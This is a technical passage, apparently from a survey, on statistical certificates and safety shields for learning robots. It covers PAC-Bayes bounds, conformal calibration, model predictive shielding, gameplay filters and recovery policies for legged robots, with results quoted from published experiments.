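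These calculations treat the 30 runs as independent. Three runs in the same room are likely to turn out alike, as they did in the room the robot never finished, so the true uncertainty is larger. The real-robot results are consistent with the bound of 0.708 but do not rule out a true rate slightly below it.

### What a bound of 0.708 allows

A safety bound of 0.708 allows a collision in 29% of runs. The bound is an average over rooms, so a robot that never collided in 71% of rooms and always collided in the rest would also meet it. A homeowner therefore learns little from it about how safe the robot would be in their own home. A robot that barely met the bound would have about a 3% chance of driving through ten new rooms, once each, without a collision.

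The bound also covers only runs of up to 20 seconds, with a new random code for each run. It would not apply if an engineer picked one code and used it for every run.

### Rooms that differ from the Lab

The theorem assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. In these experiments they did not, because the Lab was a simulator and the real rooms were in one university building. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption but give three reasons to trust the guarantee anyway. First, they built the Lab from realistic room layouts and furniture models, and matched the simulated robot's movements and camera position to the real one. Second, real tests in earlier PAC-Bayes work on robots had consistently agreed with the bounds. Third, they consider a certificate useful even if the distribution shifts slightly.

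The first two reasons make it plausible that the bound will roughly hold in similar rooms, but they don't guarantee it. The theorem has no term for the size of the shift, so nobody can calculate how much to subtract from the bound for a glass table or a dark hallway. The team also selected the ten real rooms to match the Lab in furniture and difficulty, so the tests provide little evidence about homes that look different.

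Hsu and colleagues say the guarantee needs many Lab rooms because it assumes almost nothing about the distribution of rooms. They want the bound to lie within ten percentage points of the measured performance, which takes at least a few hundred rooms. They suggest that university groups could pool their robots and automate the resetting of rooms. The theorem requires only that the robot be evaluated in all N rooms, so a team could train in a small, representative selection and use the others just for scoring.

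Later papers change different parts of the theory. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound for data in which each step depends on the one before. The bound includes the mixing time, which is roughly how long a process takes to stop depending on where it started. It gives informative results for Soft Actor-Critic, the learning algorithm that Hsu and colleagues modified. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses controllers built from networks whose structure guarantees stability, so the statistical bound only has to cover how well the controller performs.

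### Testing a finished system

A simpler way to certify the robot's policy is to freeze it and test it in rooms not used in training. With one run in each of 1,000 such rooms, a standard bound is only 0.048 below the measured average at 99% confidence, and this method needs neither a prior nor random codes. PAC-Bayes, however, can use the same rooms for both training and certification. This advantage matters in a physical Lab, where every room costs money, but much less in a simulator that can generate more rooms.

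Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, apply this kind of test to a learned safe set. A neural network estimates the reachability value from known equations of motion, here for three simulated cars that must not collide. The test then has three steps:

1. Draw N random states from the region that the network considers safe.
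2. Simulate the learned backup policy from each state and count the failures, k.
3. Choose a small β, the accepted probability that the sample is misleading, and find the smallest ε for which k or fewer failures in N would have a probability of at most β if the true failure rate were ε.

*Scenario-based verification*, named after the random scenarios it samples, shows with confidence 1 − β that at most a fraction ε of the region is unsafe. For k = 0, the condition is (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. The same formula shows, with 95% confidence, that a robot that completes fifty runs without a crash has a crash probability of at most nearly 6%.

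An earlier version of the method accepted only regions with no failures in the sample, which limited the certified region to 56% of the state space, at 99.999% safety. By tolerating 731 failures in 3,684,118 samples, Lin and Bansal could certify 81% of the space at 99.974% safety, with β at 10⁻¹⁶. At that safety level, up to about one state in 3,800 may be unsafe.

These percentages are not comparable with the 70.8% for unseen rooms, because Lin and Bansal know the equations of motion exactly and certify random states in one fixed environment. A real robot also doesn't visit states at random. If its task policy often drives close to the edge of the safe region, it may encounter the network's errors much more often than random sampling would.

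### Conformal prediction

The same paper proves that *conformal prediction* reduces to scenario-based verification, so the two methods give the same guarantee here. Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to calculate an allowance for future ones. Suppose engineers let the backup policy drive from 99 test states and record how much the safety critic underestimated the danger each time. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 12 centimetres, as the allowance. If the critic predicts a clearance of 20 centimetres in a new state, the shield subtracts the allowance and uses 8 centimetres.

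The allowance covers the new error with at least 95% probability, because that error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking and is no larger than the allowance in 95 of them. This argument requires the new state to be *exchangeable* with the test states, meaning that shuffling all 100 states would not change their joint probabilities. In rare cases, the error can still exceed the allowance by any amount.

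A shield can itself break this condition. In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025) calibrated five critics for a simulated car overtaking another vehicle with oncoming traffic, using data collected with an ordinary shield. Once they added the allowance, the shield intervened earlier and the car reached different states.

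Without a shield, the car collided or left the road in 46% of 50 trials. Shields with a single critic reduced this to between 2% and 22%, depending on the critic, and a shield that combined all five reduced it to 4%. The worst critic had the largest allowance, 2.7 times that of the best. Tabbara and colleagues attribute its poor performance to frequent interventions, which put the backup policy in situations it had not encountered in training.

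They therefore add a second stage, freezing the complete system and testing it on fresh runs, much as Lin and Bansal do. These runs account for the changed behaviour, as long as the starting states match those in actual use. The precision depends on the number of runs. For example, if 2 of 50 runs fail, the true failure rate could be as high as about 12% at 95% confidence.

### Calibrating the obstacle detector

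Calibration can also be applied to the robot's perception. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) starts with an existing network that draws boxes around obstacles, and enlarges the boxes to allow for the network's mistakes. In each of about 400 calibration rooms, it finds the smallest enlargement that covers every obstacle from every sampled viewpoint. The worst viewpoint determines this enlargement, so it does not depend on the route the robot takes. This avoids the problem that undermined the first stage of Tabbara and colleagues' method, in which the shield affected its own data.

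Hsu and colleagues argued that conformal guarantees hold only on average over many possible calibration sets, while PAC-Bayes guarantees hold with high confidence for the particular rooms used. Dixit and colleagues get a high-confidence conformal guarantee by using a slightly higher percentile. For 85% safety at 99% confidence with 400 rooms, that is roughly the 89th percentile of the measured enlargements instead of the 85th.

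The resulting enlargement was 73 centimetres, which would block many doorways if it stayed that large. But as the robot moves, it sees each obstacle from new positions and treats only the overlap of the enlarged boxes as occupied. If every box contains the obstacle, the overlap does too, so the guarantee still holds as the free space grows. A planner that accounts for momentum then keeps the robot within this space.

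Dixit and colleagues tested the system on a real Unitree Go1 in 30 arrangements of chairs, and it avoided collisions in 90% of the trials. A version that averaged the detector's errors over viewpoints, and so enlarged the boxes by only 2 centimetres, collided in half of its trials. With 30 trials each, the 95% intervals for the collision-free rate are about 0.74 to 0.97 and 0.33 to 0.67. Because these intervals do not overlap, this is firmer evidence of an improvement than the comparison between Sim-to-Lab-to-Real and SQRL.

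The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, so it does not apply to a room with people walking through it. It also assumes that the robot knows its own position and that the simulated calibration rooms represent the real ones.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

All these certificates rest on data collected before deployment. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, instead update the allowance while the robot is working, which addresses Hsu and colleagues' suggestion that a shield should adapt to each new place. After every step, the system recalculates the danger of the last action from the new observation. If the critic had underestimated the danger by more than the allowance, the step counts as an error. The system then applies the rule

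αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ),

where α is the target error rate, λ sets the speed of adjustment and errₜ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The allowance covers a fraction 1 − αₜ of the errors seen so far, so a lower αₜ makes the shield more cautious.

With α = 0.05 and λ = 0.1, each error lowers αₜ by 0.095 and each step without an error raises it by 0.005, so it takes 19 error-free steps to cancel one error. This keeps the long-run error rate near one in 20 even when conditions change, because the rule adjusts to the errors that occur and makes no assumption about their distribution. The limit is looser over short periods. If αₜ also starts at 0.05, the theorem allows errors in up to about 10% of the first 200 steps.

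In two simulated driving tasks based on camera images, this shield had fewer safety violations than one with a fixed threshold, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft". It limits how often the critic's estimates are too optimistic, but it does not limit how often the robot crashes or certify the backup policy. The system checks each estimate against another estimate from the same critic, so if the critic overlooks a glass door both before and after a step, the system records no error and the allowance does not grow.

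## Shields that simulate a fallback before each action

A safety critic's score is a prediction, and a shield that relies on it can't easily detect its errors. If a good simulator of the robot is available, the shield can use that instead. Before each action, the shield simulates the action followed by the backup policy, and checks that the robot ends up somewhere it can stay safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced this method.

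A shield that simulates a fallback needs a model of the robot, as does a shield computed in advance. But it only simulates a few seconds from the current state instead of computing the whole safe set, which takes little computation even for a walking robot. The obstacles can also be in new places each time, as long as the sensors locate them accurately.

### Checking one action

The designer supplies a backup policy and a set of *invariant states*, from which this policy keeps the robot safe forever. For the cart, these are the states in which it stands still short of the wall. A state is *recoverable* if the backup policy can bring the robot from there to an invariant state within N steps, without entering the failure set on the way. At each decision, the shield does the following:

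1. It simulates the proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches an invariant state without failing, the real robot executes the proposed action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

Suppose the cart is 1.3 metres from the wall, moving towards it at 2 m/s, makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and can brake at 2 m/s². If the task policy proposes to hold speed, the cart will be 1.10 metres from the wall after one step and will need 1.00 metre to stop, so the shield accepts the action. If it proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s², the cart will be 1.095 metres away at 2.1 m/s and will need 1.103 metres to stop, so the shield rejects the action and the cart brakes.

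After one step of braking, the cart is 1.11 metres from the wall and moving at 1.8 m/s, and it needs 0.81 metres to stop from that speed. The task policy can therefore take over again at the next decision if its new proposal passes the check.

The cart takes ten steps to stop from 2 m/s. If the simulation covered only five, it would end with the cart still moving at 1 m/s, and the shield would reject even an action that held the cart's speed constant. A short simulation therefore makes the robot slower but not less safe. The same applies when the computer runs out of time, because Bastani's shield can reject an action if its simulation is unfinished.

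The shield is this cautious because it requires the simulation to end in an invariant state. A weaker shield might only check for a collision within five steps of braking. At 0.9 metres from the wall and 2 m/s, the cart can no longer stop in time, but after five steps of braking it would still be 15 centimetres short of the wall, so the weaker shield would not detect the coming collision.

### Why the robot stays safe forever

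Bastani uses the same induction as Alshiekh and colleagues, with recoverable states in place of the winning region:

- The robot starts in an invariant state, which is recoverable by definition.
- If the shield accepts an action, the simulation has just shown that the next state is recoverable.
- If the shield rejects an action, the backup policy acts. The current state is recoverable, so this policy leads from it to an invariant state without a failure. The next state lies on that path and is therefore recoverable too.

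As before, the task policy can be anything, and the backup policy doesn't have to be good at recovering. A poor backup policy can recover from fewer states, so the shield intervenes more often, but the robot still never fails. In Recovery RL, by contrast, a poor backup policy could let the robot crash.

These shields assume that the simulator predicts the robot's motion exactly, with no randomness, and that the sensors are accurate. They also assume that the backup policy can keep the robot in the invariant states, which is trivial for a parked cart but not for a robot that has to balance.

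Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. The backup policy has two parts. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, steers the cart and pole into a region around the upright position, and a standard feedback controller then holds the pole upright. An optimisation program computes a region where this controller provably succeeds. The computation assumes that polynomials describe the system's motion, which is only approximately true for the cart and pole, so the guarantee isn't strict.

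The task was to drive to the right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. In runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, the learned task policy was safe even without a shield, and the shield only slowed it down. In runs of 1,000 steps, the unshielded policy spent almost no time within the limit, while the shielded policy stayed within it throughout. A version without the neural network was just as safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave the region where the feedback controller works.

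### Backup barrier functions and gatekeeper

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares model predictive shielding with two other ways a shield can use the same backup policy.

*Backup barrier functions* adjust the task policy's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. At 1.3 metres and 2 m/s, the cart would have 0.3 metres to spare after full braking. The filter lets this spare distance shrink no faster than a fixed multiple of its current size. With a multiple of 5 per second, the limit is 1.5 m/s. Holding speed would shrink the distance at 2 m/s, so the filter brakes gently, at about 0.5 m/s². Model predictive shielding would let the cart hold speed here, but it brakes fully when it intervenes.

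Shields that hand full control to a backup policy can keep a legged robot from making progress on its task. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) tested a filter that switches between a task policy and a backup policy on a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, under adversarial disturbances. The filter switched so often that the robot made no meaningful progress. A learned barrier function, which adjusts commands without simulating a fallback, let the robot walk forward and kept it safe in all 50 trials, compared with 16% of trials without a filter.

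The other alternative, *gatekeeper*, runs the same simulations as model predictive shielding but tries several switching times. It looks for the longest time the task policy can continue before the backup policy has to take over. On a highway, for example, the backup policy might move the car to an empty lane two lanes over. If the car is about to draw level with a vehicle in the lane between, that vehicle will soon block the manoeuvre. Model predictive shielding therefore changes lanes while it still can, even though the car's own lane is clear. Gatekeeper doesn't intervene, because its simulations show that the car can pass the other vehicle and then change lanes.

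The drawback of gatekeeper is that the car has no usable backup while the two vehicles are level, so its safety then depends on the simulator having correctly predicted several seconds of the task policy's driving and the other vehicle's motion. With model predictive shielding, the backup policy can always take over at the next step. For the cart and its fixed wall, gatekeeper has no advantage, since braking later never helps.

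Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the task policy act in every state where model predictive shielding does, because switching after one step is one of the options gatekeeper tries. They prove a similar result for backup barrier functions. If the barrier filter is inactive in a recoverable state and in all nearby recoverable states, the task policy can run unchanged for at least a short time while the state remains recoverable. The end of that time is a valid switching time, so gatekeeper doesn't intervene either. In practice, gatekeeper tries only whole time steps, so it could miss a valid switching time shorter than one step.

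They compared the filters in two simulations. In one, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The only refuge was a pocket in the side wall. The other used the highway scenario with a detailed model of tyre forces.

| | Backup barrier function | Model predictive shielding | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
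| Hallway: time under the unmodified task policy | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | No | No | Yes |
| Highway: time under the unmodified task policy | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |
| Highway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the hallway, the first two filters sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot waited for one pass and then drove to the goal. Gatekeeper took 10.9 milliseconds per decision when it tried the switching times one after another, compared with 1.3 for model predictive shielding, but trying them in parallel removed the difference. These are averages of five trials in scenarios that suit gatekeeper, with a simulator that predicts the obstacle's motion perfectly. Kim and colleagues add that all three filters depend on the accuracy of the model and the quality of the backup policy.

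### When something can push the robot

Simulating the fallback once is enough only if the future is predictable. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), Li and Bastani added a random disturbance to every step and noted that no shield can then guarantee safety in general. If the disturbances have no size limit, for example, a push could be hard enough to topple the robot whatever the shield does.

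When disturbances have a known limit, a shield can try to allow for all of them. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2023) did this in *ISAACS* by simulating the backup policy and drawing bounds around its path that contain every position the disturbances could lead to. These bounds are cautious, and Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) report in *Gameplay Filters* that this filter intervened five times as often as one based on exact reachability analysis. A shield can instead simulate several random disturbances, but this gives only a statistical guarantee and requires engineers to know how likely each disturbance is.

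Nguyen and colleagues instead simulate one disturbance, chosen to be as harmful as possible. They train a neural network in advance to make the robot fall, and the shield simulates the backup policy against this adversary. If the adversary is the worst possible, a robot that withstands it will also withstand every other disturbance within the limit. They call this shield a *gameplay filter* because each check simulates a short game between the learned backup policy and the adversary.

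### Training the robot and its adversary

The backup policy and the adversary train against each other in a simulator, using the ISAACS method. A shared critic learns the value of this game, which satisfies

V(s) = max( g(s), min( l(s), min over u of max over d of V(s′) ) ).

The safety margin g is positive when the robot has fallen, and l is positive until the robot reaches a stable stance. The robot picks its motor commands u first, so the adversary can respond to them when it picks a push d. A negative V means that the robot can reach a stable stance without falling first, whatever the adversary does.

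Two networks that train against each other may learn to beat only their latest opponent. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac therefore keep a leaderboard of earlier versions and rank them by playing them against one another. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest updating the backup policy less often than the adversary, so the adversary has time to find the backup policy's weaknesses.

Training can still cycle without converging. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by giving the three networks a fixed order. The critic leads and takes into account how both policies will react to its updates. The backup policy follows, and the adversary, which learns fastest, responds last. Wang and colleagues prove that if the networks start close enough to a *local minimax equilibrium*, where neither side can gain by a small change to its policy, training converges to it. A very different adversary might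 still do more harm.

In simulation, the benefit of MAGICS depended on the underlying learning algorithm. With a simple algorithm, the MAGICS controller kept a pendulum upright in 79% of games against its own adversary, compared with 60% for the standard controller. With Soft Actor-Critic, the algorithm adapted for the robot, the figures were 67% and 61%. On a real Go2, a MAGICS policy withstood 25 seconds of tugging on a rope, with forces that peaked above 120 newtons, while an ISAACS policy fell at a lower force. A person pulled the rope, so the forces in the two tests were not identical. Both policies ran in a filter based on the critic's scores, so this test doesn't show how MAGICS would perform in a gameplay filter.

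*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies MAGICS to contests between robots. It trains a separate safety filter for each player, with the opponent as the adversary. In one game, each policy receives 62 observations and controls 12 actions.

### Tugging a four-legged robot

Nguyen and colleagues built gameplay filters for two four-legged robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Go2. The simulator tracks 36 quantities, including the position, tilt and speed of the body and the angle and speed of each of the twelve joints. In training, the adversary could push or pull any point on the torso with up to 50 newtons of force. A state counts as a failure if any part other than a foot touches the ground.

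About 3.5 times per second, a computer beside the robot simulates three seconds of the game. If the simulated robot reaches a low stance on all four feet without falling, the task policy stays in control. A simple controller can hold the robot steady in that stance. The calculation ran on one core of a laptop processor, and about 70% of the delay came from the wireless link.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the S40 robot with this filter, with one that queries the trained critic, and with no filter, while a person tugged it with a rope as it walked. In a separate test, the robot crossed a slope and foam mounds up to 15 centimetres high, although training had covered only flat ground.

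| | Gameplay filter | Critic-based filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tugging: runs without a fall | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Tugging: tugs withstood | 53 of 56 | 22 of 28 | 6 of 16 |
| Tugging: lowest peak force that caused a fall | 52.7 N | 40.0 N | 41.4 N |
| Uneven ground: runs without a fall | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Uneven ground: average time to the goal in successful runs | 41.2 s | 33.5 s | 16.4 s |

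The robot fell only after tugs above the 50-newton limit when it used the gameplay filter, but it also fell after tugs within the limit when it used the critic-based filter. Nguyen and colleagues warn against close comparisons because they could not repeat the tugs exactly, and ten runs per filter are too few to show a real difference between 7 safe runs and 4. The difference on uneven ground is clearer, but there the filtered robot took two and a half times as long as the unfiltered one.

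The unfiltered robot used a simple hand-made walking controller, which is easy to improve on. Nguyen and colleagues also tested the manufacturer's controller on the Go2. It stayed upright in 7 of 10 runs, compared with 8 for the gameplay filter. Both were safe in all five of their runs within the limit, but the filter withstood a stronger tug (215 newtons compared with 135).

Training against an adversary made a larger difference to the backup policy itself. On the S40, the policy trained this way withstood 100 to 150 newtons, depending on the direction, while one trained with random disturbances withstood only 43 to 72. A random push seldom has the direction and point of contact that do the most harm, and the chance falls as the number of ways to push increases.

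In a simulated test, the robot never fell when the filter required the game to end in a stable stance, even if the filter looked only ten steps ahead. Shorter simulations did lead to more interventions. When the filter checked only for falls and looked just a few steps ahead, the robot fell more often than with no filter.

The robot must be able to hold its fallback stance. Bastani computed his invariant region, whereas Nguyen and colleagues chose theirs by experiment. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) illustrates the risk with a Go2 jumping across a 25-centimetre gap. A filter that only required the robot to reach the far side often got it there, but the robot could still fall while landing or trying to steady itself. A filter that also required it to stay safe afterwards succeeded significantly more often.

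### When the adversary is not the worst case

In a simulated game, a fall is a more reliable result than survival. If the simulator is accurate, a fall means that a push within the limit can defeat the backup policy. If the robot survives, there may still be a worse push that the adversary never learned.

This can cause the cart to crash. Suppose gusts of wind can cut its braking from 2 m/s² to 1.6, but the adversary has learned only gusts that cut it to 1.8. A proposed action would leave the cart 1.15 metres from the wall, moving at 2 m/s. In the simulation the cart stops within 1.11 metres, so the filter accepts the action. In the strongest wind it needs 1.25 metres to stop, so it hits the wall.

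Nguyen and colleagues measured how far their gameplay filter was from the ideal. For each control scheme, they trained a new adversary with the same force limit to exploit that scheme's weaknesses, and ran 1,000 simulated games. The gameplay filter kept the robot safe in 84% to 89% of games under random pushes, but in only 3% against the adversary trained to defeat it. Against that same adversary, the critic-based filter kept the robot safe in 10% of games, and the backup policy alone in 17%. The critic-based filter kept the robot safe in 44% of games against the adversary trained to defeat the critic-based filter.

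The filter therefore does not protect the robot from every push of up to 50 newtons, even in simulation. The rope tests didn't reveal this because a person with a rope doesn't search for the robot's weak points. Ordinary knocks are unlikely to hit them either, but the argument for simulating only one disturbance depends on that disturbance being the worst. Nguyen and colleagues say the method should not be the only safeguard on a system where a failure would be unacceptable.

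They still prefer simulation to the critic's score, which they found was often unreliable or too cautious. The simulation runs the actual backup policy, so most of the uncertainty comes from the disturbance. It also records the fall that each intervention was meant to prevent, so engineers can inspect it afterwards.

### Shield-Loco: searching for safer footsteps

A fixed backup policy ignores the task, so every intervention interrupts the robot's progress. *Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski et al., 2026) replaces the backup policy with a search for safer footsteps. On their Go2 robot, a walking policy turns target foot positions into joint movements. The filter changes only these targets, to keep the robot from touching obstacles or stepping on things such as phones and cables.

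The filter simulates the next five planned footsteps, which takes about 150 steps of the physics simulator. If it predicts no collision, the robot follows the plan. Otherwise, the filter generates 512 random variations of the plan and moves any footstep target that lies on an obstacle to a free spot nearby. It simulates these variations and averages them, giving the most weight to those with good walking and few collisions. It repeats this three times. A learned value function estimates how well the robot will do after the last simulated footstep. Planning runs about three times per second, while the walking policy updates the joints 50 times per second, so a slow search doesn't make the robot lose its balance.

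In simulated clutter, the robot touched obstacles in about 30 time steps per episode, substantially fewer than without a filter and fewer than with two filters that treat the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle. The plans themselves contained only about 8 to 10 violations per episode. Most of the remaining contacts happened while a leg was swinging between two safe footholds or when the walking policy took an extra step.

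More computation did not always help. In one version, increasing the number of search rounds from three to six cut violations in the plans from 9.1 to 6.5 but raised actual violations from 28.6 to 45.8. The longer search took 639 milliseconds instead of 259, and the robot had already moved by the time the search finished.

On the real Go2, every run finished successfully, but Shirwatkar and colleagues do not report how many collisions occurred. They state that the filter does not guarantee safety. It treats collisions as large penalties, and its plans do not have to end in a state where the robot can stay safe. A plan with five collision-free footsteps may therefore leave no safe sixth step, so Bastani's induction does not apply. The filter also needs a map with the exact shape and position of every obstacle.

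## Walking robots with learned recovery policies

A walking robot that stops moving its legs in mid-stride falls over, so its backup policy needs a skill such as regaining balance or slowing down from a run. Gameplay filters simulate this skill before each decision, whereas other designs for legged robots rely on a few hand-set limits or a single pass through a learned network. These designs are much faster, but the robot acts on their predictions without checking them first.

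### New gaits learned on the real robot

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) let a physical four-legged robot practise new gaits. The task policy chooses how often the robot steps, how long each leg stays in the air, how the legs are timed and, in some tasks, how far apart the feet land. A conventional controller turns these choices into motor torques 250 times per second.

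Instead of a safety critic, the shield uses a hand-set *trigger set*. On a simulated Unitree Laikago, the backup policy takes over if any of these limits is broken:

- The body is lower than 0.4 metres or higher than 0.55 metres.
- It rolls or pitches by more than 0.26 radians (15 degrees).
- It moves sideways faster than 0.5 m/s or rolls faster than 0.5 radians per second.

The robot has fallen if its body drops below 0.1 metres. The shield checks the robot's current state and ignores the proposed action, so the limits on that state must leave the backup policy enough room to recover. Yang and colleagues derived their first limits from how far the robot would have to step to come to rest, then adjusted them on the real robot while a random policy controlled it.

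To prevent rapid switching between the two policies, the shield uses a simplified model of the body's movement to predict the robot's motion under the task policy before handing back control. The backup policy keeps control if any of the next 10 predicted steps (0.16 seconds in total) breaks a limit. The task policy learns from the actions it proposes (action relabelling) and loses a point for every step on which the backup policy acts.

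In simulation, this method led to 48.6% fewer falls than the comparison methods, averaged over four tasks. The table shows the results for one of these tasks, a "catwalk" in which the robot places its left and right feet close together.

| Simulated catwalk | Falls in training | Uses of the backup policy | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| Look-ahead of 10 steps | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
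| Look-ahead of 20 steps | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Halving the limits on sideways speed and roll rate reduced falls from 335 to 275, but the final reward dropped to 677.

Recovery RL's poor result in this comparison may come from how Yang and colleagues pretrained its critic rather than from the use of a learned critic. They pretrained it on a policy that tries to make the robot fall, so its risk estimates are based on much worse behaviour than the robot will show. In the original Recovery RL, the critic estimates the risk under the protected robot's own combined policy.

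The hardware tests used a Unitree A1, which weighs 12.7 kilograms.

| Task on the real robot | Practice time | Falls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gait | 45 minutes | 0 | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Catwalk | 29 minutes | 0 | Feet 40.9% closer together |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 minutes | Fewer than 5 | Up to four jumps in a row instead of two |

These times add up to 102 minutes, although the abstract gives 115. The robot learned the first two gaits from scratch and started the third with a policy from simulation. In the first round of catwalk practice, the robot also avoided falls with Recovery RL, but the backup policy controlled 75.6% of the steps, compared with 6.8% for the new method. With the other methods, the robot fell before completing the ten runs needed for a single update.

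In these hardware tests, Yang and colleagues used a conventional controller tuned in simulation as the backup policy, which worked better on the real robot than the one they had trained in simulation. They also switched off the look-ahead to save computing time and instead let the backup policy keep control for a full second. The hardware results are therefore good evidence for the hand-set limits, but only simulated results support the learned backup policy and the look-ahead. The paper's theorem bounds how much an inaccurate model can reduce task performance in a linear system, but it does not bound the number of falls.

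### Agile But Safe: running among obstacles

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses collisions while a robot is running. The robot, a Unitree Go1, does all its learning in simulation, before deployment. The task policy controls all twelve joints and is rewarded for reaching a goal quickly and penalized for collisions. It detects obstacles from 11 distances, measured along rays spread across the 90 degrees in front of the robot. On the real robot, another network estimates these distances from depth camera images.

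The shield uses a *reach-avoid value*, which predicts whether the robot will reach its goal without a collision. It satisfies

V(s) = max( g(s), min( l(s), V(s′) ) ),

where g is positive in a collision, l is positive until the robot is within half a metre of the goal, and s′ is the state that follows if the task policy acts. The gameplay filter's equation also includes the best possible action and the worst possible push. Here V describes only what this particular task policy will do. If the episode ends before the robot arrives, that counts as a failure too, so a positive V can mean a coming collision or just a robot that will get stuck.

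He and colleagues recorded 200,000 simulated episodes of the finished task policy and trained the value network on them, using a discounted form of the equation with γ at 0.999999. The raw collision signal is −1 before a collision and +1 at impact. They replaced its last ten values before each collision with a ramp from −0.8 to 1. The shielded robot collided in 5.7% of simulated runs with the ramp and 14.7% without it. This fits the finding from Sim-to-Lab-to-Real that a graded signal trains a better critic, although near misses still don't affect the signal here.

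When V reaches −0.05, the recovery policy takes over. It has learned to follow velocity commands as quickly as possible, and it may put the robot's knees on the ground to brake. The commands come from a search through the value network, whose inputs are the robot's velocity, the position of the goal and the 11 distances:

1. The search starts from the robot's current forward, sideways and turning speeds.
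2. It tries other speeds in the network, with the goal and the obstacles unchanged, and rules out those for which V is −0.05 or higher.
3. Among the rest, it chooses the command that would bring the robot closest to the goal 0.05 seconds later.

The search needs only five steps of gradient descent, so it can run while the robot is moving. It assumes that the robot reaches the commanded velocity almost immediately.

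He et al. tested the system in simulation with eight obstacles in a 5.5 by 4 metre area, a much higher density than in most of the training. They trained each method three times and tested each resulting policy in 10,000 episodes.

| Simulated runs | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
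| With the shield | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Lagrangian method | 77.4% | 9.1% | 13.5% | 1.41 m/s |
| Lagrangian method with the shield | 70.5% | 2.8% | 26.7% | 1.22 m/s |

The shield prevented about three-quarters of the collisions, but the share of runs that reached the goal hardly changed. In most of the runs where it prevented a collision, the robot ended up stuck among the obstacles. He and colleagues acknowledge that dense obstacles can trap the robot and suggest giving it a memory or a rough route. With the shield, the robot collided less often and was almost 50% faster than with the Lagrangian method.

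The threshold mattered much less than in Sim-to-Lab-to-Real. At four settings between −0.001 and −0.1, the collision rate stayed between 4.3% and 5.8%.

The shielded Go1 succeeded in 9 or 10 of 10 real-world runs at each of three sites: a dim corridor, a furnished hall and a playground. Its top speed was 3.1 m/s. In the corridor it collided once, with an object that the distance network had missed. Even for ten successes in ten runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 26%, so these runs are too few to confirm the simulated collision rate of 5.7%. The robot also dodged people and a moving stroller, although the value network had learned only from stationary obstacles. He et al. warn that objects may still hit the robot if they move faster than it can under the recovery policy.

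### One filter for many walking policies

A value that describes one task policy has to be learned again whenever that policy changes. It also does not reflect the added risk if the floor is more slippery than in training. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) addresses both problems by returning to a value that assumes the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance.

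Lin and colleagues make the safety value practical to compute by leaving the legs out of their model. The model describes the robot only by its position and heading, like a small car that can drive at up to 2 m/s and turn at up to 2 radians per second. They treat any difference between the model and the real robot as a disturbance of limited size. Because the model has only three quantities, a grid of 600,000 cells is enough to compute the safety value for a whole room. They did this for 1,000 random rooms in about 35 minutes, then trained a network to predict the value from a laser scan of the surroundings and the size of the disturbance.

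While the robot walks, the filter estimates the disturbance from recent movements. If the robot has followed a command to walk straight ahead for two seconds and ends up 60 centimetres from where the car model predicted, the estimated disturbance is 0.3 m/s. The filter collects these estimates over a sliding window, drops the most extreme ones and adds two standard deviations to the average. On a slippery floor the resulting value grows, so the robot starts to avoid obstacles from farther away.

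Conformal calibration then accounts for the network's errors. In the validation rooms, the network underestimated danger by more than 49 centimetres in at most 1% of cases, so the filter intervenes once the predicted value rises above −0.49. The filter changes the walking command as little as possible, and the robot's usual walking policy carries out the new command.

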